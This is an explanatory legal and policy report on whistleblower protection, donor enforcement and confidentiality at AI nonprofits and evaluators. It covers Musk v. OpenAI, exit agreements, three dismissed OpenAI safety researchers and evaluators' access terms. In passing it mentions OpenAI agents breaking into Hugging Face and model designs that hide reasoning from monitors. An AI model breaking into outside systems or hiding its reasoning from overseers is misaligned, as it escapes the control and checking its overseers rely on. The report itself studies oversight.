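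In Britain the charity Protect runs a free, confidential advice line for charity staff and volunteers on behalf of the Charity Commission. It can help an unpaid trustee decide what to report and to whom, though it cannot give trustees the legal protection they lack. Demand for such help seems to be growing. Civil Society reported in March 2026 that calls from the charitable sector to one whistleblowing line had risen by 37%.

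These support organisations cannot compel an employer to do anything, and telling them about a concern does not usually count in law as reporting it. Conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice are normally privileged, and UK law also covers qualifying disclosures that workers make while getting that advice. Conversations with an adviser who is not acting as a lawyer have less protection. Such conversations can be risky. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety employees it dismissed in autumn 2026 partly concerns contact with an outside safety organisation. The researcher would do best to see a lawyer before describing the test result to anyone else, and to keep any earlier questions general. It would also be sensible to ask who funds a support organisation, since the adviser may depend on the same foundation as the evaluator.

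## What donors can find out, report and enforce

If the misspent grant came from the foundation that provides 60% of the hypothetical evaluator's income, the foundation is the main victim. Anti-retaliation laws do almost nothing for it, because they prohibit employers from punishing people who work for them, and a donor doesn't work for the organisation it funds. Even the EU directive, the broadest of these laws, protects only people who learned of the breach through work.

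A few donors are protected on other grounds. The federal criminal ban on retaliation covers a donor who informs law enforcement, and the whistleblower policy that New York requires larger nonprofits to have would cover a donor who sits on the board. A foundation's programme officer, who manages its grants, may have ordinary whistleblower protection against the foundation but has none against the evaluator.

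### What donors know and what they risk

Donors mostly know what the nonprofit tells them. Form 990 shows total income, broad categories of spending and the pay of senior people, and audited accounts show how much money the organisation holds under donors' restrictions. Neither would reveal that the evaluator had charged three researchers' salaries to the wrong grant. The evaluator writes its own progress reports. A funder can inspect the ledger only if the grant agreement allows it, so funders often depend on someone inside to tell them when there is a reason to look.

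A donor who then speaks up could face a defamation suit from the evaluator or its director. Truth is a defence, and American courts generally protect good-faith statements to the authorities or to people with a shared interest, such as another funder of the same project. In California and New York, a defendant sued over speech on a public issue can also ask the court to dismiss the case early and make the claimant pay their legal costs. In England the claimant must show serious harm to reputation. A public accusation based on one employee's account is the riskiest option, because the donor may be unable to prove it without exposing the employee.

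A nonprofit may also stop inviting a critical donor to briefings or refuse further gifts, and no law prevents this. The donor keeps only the rights in the grant agreement, such as the right to a final account of how the money was spent. The evaluator is unlikely to risk offending the foundation that provides 60% of its funding, but a person who gives $20,000 a year has no such influence.

Some donors give anonymously and would not want a dispute to identify them. Charities report their major donors to the IRS, but most can remove the names from the public copy. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must also give the names to the state attorney general. Private foundations have less privacy, because their public returns list their grants. Lawsuits can also expose donors. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on several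 nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of them, The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked in its subpoena who funded the group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a way to find out who was behind groups that had opposed the company.

### Who can enforce a gift

A donor no longer owns money given to a charity. The charity holds it for the public's benefit, and in most American states the attorney general enforces the charitable purpose. This arrangement protects charities from lawsuits by every disappointed supporter, but it leaves enforcement to offices with few staff.

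The rule can prevent even a donor who specified a purpose from suing. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport up to $250,000 for scholarships in health-related subjects. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation alleged that the money had gone into general funds. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue because it had reserved no right to control the gift. The facts closely resemble those at the invented evaluator.

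The result can differ when the agreement says what happens if the charity breaks its terms. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery under an agreement that would move the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. The donor complained that UCLA had appointed someone unqualified, and a California appeal court allowed the donor to sue.

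Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code allows several parties to sue over a breach of charitable trust, including the attorney general, the charity's officers and directors, anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets, and a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue. A grant agreement is therefore the simplest way for a donor to gain a right to sue, and in most states a funder can enforce a signed contract even without such a statute. Directors must sue while they hold office, but California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that they may continue the suit if they later lose their seats.

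Donors can also sue for fraud, because fraud law deals with their own loss. The donor must show that someone knowingly made a false statement of fact and that the donor reasonably relied on it. A promise counts as a false statement if the person who made it never intended to keep it, but this is difficult to prove. James Huntsman sued the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints to recover about $5 million in tithes, alleging that it had misled members about how it paid for a shopping centre. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him in 2025 because it found no evidence of a false statement. A director who diverts a grant after honestly promising to respect its terms has broken the agreement but has not committed fraud. Sending the donor a false spending report to secure the next payment could be fraud.

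English law gives donors no broader right to sue. Under section 115 of the Charities Act 2011, the charity, its trustees or "any person interested" in it can sue over how it is run, but they normally need the Charity Commission's permission. The Court of Appeal held in *Re Hampton Fuel Allotment Charity* (1988) that an interested person generally needs an interest materially greater than, or different from, that of an ordinary member of the public. It is unclear whether a gift alone is enough. A British funder is better off making a contract, which it can enforce as a party, or complaining to the Commission.

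### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested how much of this applies to a nonprofit that develops AI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed in federal court in August.

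Musk claimed that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. He alleged that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken this trust by building a profit-making company and had enriched themselves. The court record included a September 2017 email in which Musk refused to continue funding without a firm commitment to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

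OpenAI denied wrongdoing and called the suit harassment by a competitor. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts carried no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that Musk had pushed for a profit-making entity and tried to control it. They also said a nonprofit board still ran OpenAI and its mission had not changed. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the profit-making arm, which had generated value for the nonprofit.

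The lack of a written contract weakened Musk's case against OpenAI. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without one, his lawyer answered that the relationship was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She considered it "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

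In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing in part that Musk had no right to sue. Its first argument was that he had never given OpenAI any cash. His early gifts went through YC.org, which accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later ones went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to such a fund get an immediate tax deduction, but the fund owns the money and they can only recommend which charities receive it. The motion relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue his fund over its fees.

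OpenAI also argued that even a direct donor could not sue without a right to get the property back, citing *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court decision. Finally, it argued that Musk's supposed conditions only repeated OpenAI's published mission. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law.

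Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected all three arguments in January 2026 (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). She distinguished *Pinkert* because that donor had complained about fees, whereas Musk was complaining about the charity that finally received his money, through gifts he had recommended and the funds had made. She feared that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement. She read *Holt* as allowing anyone with a "sufficient special interest" to sue, and the *Restatement* now lists the person who created the trust among those who may sue. On the last argument, she found that a condition can match a charity's mission and still be specific, as when someone gives a university money for medical research. But the evidence conflicted on whether Musk had attached any conditions, so she left that for trial.

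The judge also held that Musk could use section 5142 even though OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, because its assets, main office and activities were in California. This would help donors to any AI nonprofit that incorporates in one state and works in another.

Her ruling favours donors, but she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law, so California's own courts need not follow it. OpenAI reasonably argued that no California appeal court had clearly adopted the *Restatement*'s wider rule. The donor in *L.B. Research* also had a written agreement that specified where the money would go next, and Musk had nothing comparable.

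By the trial in April 2026, only two claims against OpenAI remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). Musk wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it. The time limits for suing were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023.

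Jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they had found the claims out of time, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. They therefore never decided whether the gifts had conditions or whether OpenAI broke them. Musk said he would appeal and requested a separate final judgment so that he could, but the judge had not entered one when the commentary appeared, some time after 10 August. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (26 November 2026) mentions only his stated intention to appeal. Other claims in the same case, mostly about competition, are still open, as are OpenAI's counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI deny. Few donors are also competitors, but any donor who sues may face counterclaims.

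### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it works, had no difficulty over the right to act. They negotiated with OpenAI while Musk was suing it, and announced terms in October 2025. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said that she would not object to the restructuring on the following conditions:

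- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, leaving aside shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

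California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement, which also committed OpenAI to staying in the state. Campaigners found in September 2026 that only the chair, Zico Kolter, met the last of Delaware's conditions, with about a month left to meet it.

The terms fall well short of what Musk wanted, since the restructuring went ahead and Altman kept his post. But they took effect without a trial, while Musk's lawsuit led to no court-ordered changes. He had also asked to sue as a relator, and OpenAI's motion says his application was denied. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes Gonzalez Rogers as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. A donor who wants to influence a restructuring will probably achieve more by giving the attorney general evidence early than by suing afterwards.

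### What staff know and donors do not

Much of Musk's evidence came from documents that OpenAI and Microsoft had to hand over during the lawsuit. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer of assets or the details of the cap on investors' profits, but the employees must have known at least that they had a new employer. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were "aware of these plans".

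Someone inside could have told the donors years earlier. But a tip can also start the time limit for a donor to sue for fraud, which runs from when the donor learned, or should have learned, of the facts. A funder that receives a credible report from a staff member and waits four years for the problem to resolve itself may lose its right to sue.

Staff take a risk when they report misconduct to a donor, because most of the laws that might protect them cover only reports to listed recipients. Section 4712 lists the official who oversees a federal grant, but neither it nor the main California and New York statutes list private foundations. An employee in San Francisco who tells a federal agency about a misspent federal grant has made a protected disclosure, but one who tells a foundation about the same misuse of its money probably has not.

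A funder's representative on the evaluator's board may be an exception. A director arguably has authority over the researcher, as California's section 1102.5 requires, and the researcher could report to the representative as a director. The evaluator could still argue that the researcher was really reporting to the funder.

In Britain, an employer can make it easier for staff to make protected reports to a donor. Under section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a report that follows a procedure the employer has authorised counts as a report to the employer, even if it goes to someone else. If the London evaluator added a sentence to its whistleblower policy naming the foundation as a recipient, the researcher could write to the foundation without meeting the stricter conditions for other external reports.

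A foundation's grant agreement can require the grantee to adopt a whistleblower policy, to let staff contact the foundation about the grant and not to punish anyone who does. Normally only the foundation could enforce these promises, but English law lets someone outside the contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, and American courts sometimes allow this when the parties clearly meant to benefit that person. A foundation that wants to protect staff who contact it should therefore state in the agreement that staff may enforce these terms.

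Foundations can also require grantees to report some complaints. Since 2018 the National Science Foundation has required grantees to notify it when they find that a lead researcher on its grant has harassed someone, or when they put the researcher on leave over such an allegation. Grantees need not report every complaint, which protects people against unproven accusations. For an AI evaluator, a similar clause could cover findings that someone misspent a grant or altered a test result. The clause should also require the evaluator to leave out the complainant's name, since the notice could otherwise expose the whistleblower to everyone who handles it.

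### The foundation's options at the invented evaluator

Suppose $400,000 of the foundation's annual $3.6 million grant went to the wrong project, and only the researcher might tell the foundation. If the grant agreement allows inspection, the foundation could examine the accounts as a routine check without revealing that anyone had spoken to it. But if it has never inspected a grantee before, the director may still guess that someone did.

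Once it has confirmed the problem, the foundation could approve the spending after the fact, since donors can generally agree to change a restriction. This would be reasonable if the other project was useful and the director had moved the money only to meet payroll. The foundation could also subtract $400,000 from its next payment, if the agreement permits, which would cut the evaluator's total income by about 7%.

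Demanding repayment would be harder on the evaluator. It cannot use its federal grant to repay a private debt, so any money it couldn't take from reserves would have to come from fees paid by the AI company. That would make the evaluator more dependent on the client that asked it to soften a test result.

The foundation could sue for breach of the grant agreement in any of the four cities, but legal costs could easily consume much of the $400,000. Without a signed agreement, it would have only an uncertain claim to enforce a charitable trust. That claim would be stronger in San Francisco, after the Musk ruling, than in a state that follows the Connecticut decision. The foundation could also complain to the state attorney general or the Charity Commission, which would cost little but give it no control over the result.

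Some American private foundations must act when they learn that a grantee has diverted money. This duty applies if the evaluator they fund draws so much of its income from one source that the IRS classes it as a private foundation too. The funder must take all reasonable steps to recover the money and withhold further payments until the grantee has given assurances about the future. A funder that ignores the researcher's letter could owe tax on its own grant.

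The researcher would do better not to write to the foundation first. In San Francisco or New York, the law is much more likely to protect a report asking the evaluator's board to inform the foundation, and then a report to the attorney general. In London, the researcher could write to the foundation directly if the policy named it or the stricter conditions applied, but in Berlin such a letter would have no clear protection. If the researcher still decides that only the foundation is likely to act, it would be worth having a lawyer ask the foundation, before naming the evaluator, whether it will keep the source confidential and what it does when a grantee retaliates.

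## Confidentiality agreements and dealings between AI companies and nonprofit evaluators

Before the researcher at the invented evaluator writes to a regulator or a foundation, a lawyer will want to see everything the researcher has signed. In the employment contract, the researcher almost certainly promised to keep the evaluator's information confidential. The evaluator has made a similar promise to the AI company in an access agreement, the contract under which the company lends its unreleased model, and the company may also have asked individual testers to sign. If the researcher leaves, the evaluator may offer severance pay in exchange for further promises. These can include a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the researcher from criticising the organisation even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets.

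### Promises that the law does not enforce

American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who reported a crime, but nobody can be sure in advance that a court will do so. Several statutes offer more certainty.

The most useful legal protection for AI researchers is section 1833(b) of title 18, which Congress added in 2016. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher could therefore show a lawyer raw test logs for that purpose. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that person in a trade-secret case. The immunity does not cover a letter to a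 foundation or a journalist, or a warning about a danger that breaks no law. It also applies only to trade-secret claims, so an employer could still try to sue for breach of contract.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private organisations as well as listed companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards. An evaluator could break the rule in the same way, although its staff would rarely have anything to tell the SEC unless a client had misled investors.

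The Speak Out Act of 2022 makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in sexual harassment and assault disputes if the person signed them before the dispute arose. It would help a fellow who signed a standard contract on the first day and whose supervisor later harassed them, but it does not affect a settlement that the fellow signs afterwards.

California limits those settlements too. Once someone has filed a harassment or discrimination claim with a court or agency, a settlement may keep the payment secret but not the facts. A separate provision forbids most employers to use severance agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. That could cover disclosure of the misspent grant, but a softened report on a client's model is further from what lawmakers had in mind. The state's general whistleblower statute also forbids employers to adopt rules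 that prevent staff from reporting suspected breaches of law to the government. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent their safety staff from making the reports it protects.

Staff of federal grantees cannot waive their rights under section 4712. Under a similar clause in S. 1792, the Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, no contract, policy or condition of employment could remove the rights the bill creates, and employers could not use an agreement signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration. Because the bill covers some dangers that break no law, the clause would probably override confidentiality promises that section 1833(b) leaves enforceable.

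In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The EU whistleblower directive protects people who report properly from liability for breaking a duty of confidence, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported.

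Nearly all these rules protect individuals. They do not release the evaluator from its own contract with the AI company, and none requires the company to keep giving model access to an evaluator whose employee has reported the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Non-disparagement agreements became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when the news site Vox described the exit agreements that OpenAI gave to departing staff. These contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and a ban on revealing the promise's existence. People who refused to sign could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

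Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he had given up his equity to remain free to criticise it. The stake was worth nearly $2 million, most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual.

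In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

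In July whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's older agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators, which would break SEC rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The same month Anthropic acknowledged it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would stop doing so and would not enforce the existing ones.

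OpenAI's clause also bound people who had moved to nonprofits. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that she had signed the release. She had sold her equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest, and OpenAI had since told her informally that it would release her from the clause. For some time, then, the head of METR was contractually barred from criticising a company whose models METR tested. She said the threat of financial penalties had not affected her decisions.

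There is much less evidence about the severance terms that AI nonprofits themselves use. No leak like OpenAI's has come from an independent evaluator, which may mean that evaluators do not use such clauses or that the clauses have kept people quiet. METR has published part of its confidentiality policy, which forbids staff to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Staff may point out a specific gap in a company's safety framework, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to a given capability. Unlike a non-disparagement agreement, the policy restricts comments according to the source of the information, so staff may harshly criticise a company on the basis of public documents. METR's published description mentions no exception for warning the authorities. An evaluator could easily renounce non-disparagement clauses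 in one sentence on its website.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The 2024 dispute was about former OpenAI employees who wanted to criticise the company. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had been working with outside evaluators while still employed.

Their disagreement with the company began with the question of whether people should still be able to read AI models' reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs in summer 2026 that would make the reasoning harder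 to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact for the inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs. OpenAI says that its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. He and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal,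 an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company had opened an investigation into the leak. Security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators told him they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to Greenblatt. The researchers had turned on disappearing messages in some of those chats. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything and says he never shares confidential information with reporters.

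The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed he was really fired for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its secrets. Wang says she asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email, then opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

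OpenAI replied on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They would not give details because they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR, in the report KJZZ carried, that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. The spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

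Both sides' accounts are incomplete. After a leak, a company has grounds to worry about staff who set their messages to an outsider to disappear, because investigators cannot read deleted messages. But Korbak says the setting is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and OpenAI had assigned him to work with the people he was messaging. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it had told him which channels to use. In a letter to the company's safety committee and other leaders, the three asked for clear rules on contact with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Korbak says that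 former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

Neither nonprofit has taken a side. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked, and METR and Redwood later told the Wall Street Journal that they take confidentiality seriously. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, presumably knows what Korbak sent its investigators and could help settle part of the dispute. But it has promised to protect OpenAI's information and was seeking further access from the company that autumn.

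On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise that it would not fire staff who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models in testing, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship models on time. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the minority party they could not compel an answer. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of the House in January.

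The three researchers do not appear to have sued by early December. If they did sue, their contact with METR would probably give them little protection, because METR is neither a regulator nor their employer. Their internal warnings about opaque designs would be a more promising basis for a claim, because SB 53 might protect those warnings if they described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The researchers would have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

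In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the company was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

### What access agreements let evaluators say

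OpenAI's employees may take a risk by talking to evaluators, and evaluators also face limits on what they can do with the information. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so it asks people not to describe that work as an audit. As late as August 2025, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.

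The 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave METR and Redwood more freedom. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the nonprofits' report, and the nonprofits changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and praised the access they eventually received.

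They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had shaped their drafting and redaction decisions. This required no threat from OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not a company says so.

The evaluator's central difficulty is that if one employee discloses a danger, the company can end access for all their colleagues, and the evaluator then learns nothing about the next model. Other developers may also become more cautious about granting access. A director who asks staff to keep quiet may therefore sincerely believe that silence will do more for safety over several years. This argument becomes weaker as the danger becomes more serious, and a director can use it to justify silence about almost anything.

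In a public letter in September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Negotiations over access were under way at the time, and two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

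The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are considerably better for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content. This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

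On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers it dismissed had feared that it would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR, which did not happen. But the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

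Under the terms Apollo has described, six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This condition protects OpenAI against rumour, and a careful evaluator would want some such check, but it could also expose whistleblowers. If an employee tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety test, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, the company learns that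 someone has talked and may have few people to suspect. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help whistleblowers only if the evaluator could use the information without exposing its source.

None of the access terms reported so far mentions private warnings to a government. Agreements that let evaluators publish without approval give them the most room to alert officials, who can read the published findings and ask about the redactions. SecureBio's terms seem to give the least. Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law compels, such as a response to a court order, but this exception would not normally cover a voluntary call to a ministry.

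A recent exchange in Britain suggests that a government may learn little without legal powers. METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, and that AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions in the report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in December that the company could not give the committee the redacted information because doing so could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. METR's staff presumably know the redacted information, since METR wrote the report, but they could not share it with the committee without risking a breach of their agreement with Anthropic.

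Evaluators can at least show officials where to look. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version, and it tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. A better solution would be an exception in the access agreement to let the evaluator and its staff report a suspected crime or a serious danger, in confidence, to a named government body, and to bar the company from ending access because of the report. The company would still keep its secrets from competitors, which is the reason companies usually give for redactions.

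### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also use litigation to seek information that nonprofits hold. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home in August and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had campaigned for SB 53 while OpenAI was lobbying over the bill, and Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

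Jason Kwon of OpenAI responded that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that the company could reasonably ask about its critics' funding and any coordination with Musk. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. Kwon's explanation justifies questions about money and contact with Musk better than a demand for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, saying he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

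The request for messages with former employees is the most worrying for whistleblowers. A nonprofit can ask a court to narrow a demand that is too broad or would expose private associations, but this costs money and may fail. Someone who confides in an advocacy group or an evaluator therefore cannot assume the messages will stay private if the company later goes to court. Communications between lawyers and their clients are much safer, and groups that advise whistleblowers have good reason to keep few records.

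### The softened test result

The researcher who wants to report the softened result should first check whether the evaluator's confidentiality rules allow a report to its own board. If only the four or five people on the project may see the logs, the director could accuse the researcher of a security breach for showing them to a board member outside that group. The evaluator can prevent this by stating in both its whistleblower policy and its access agreements that the person who receives complaints may see confidential material.

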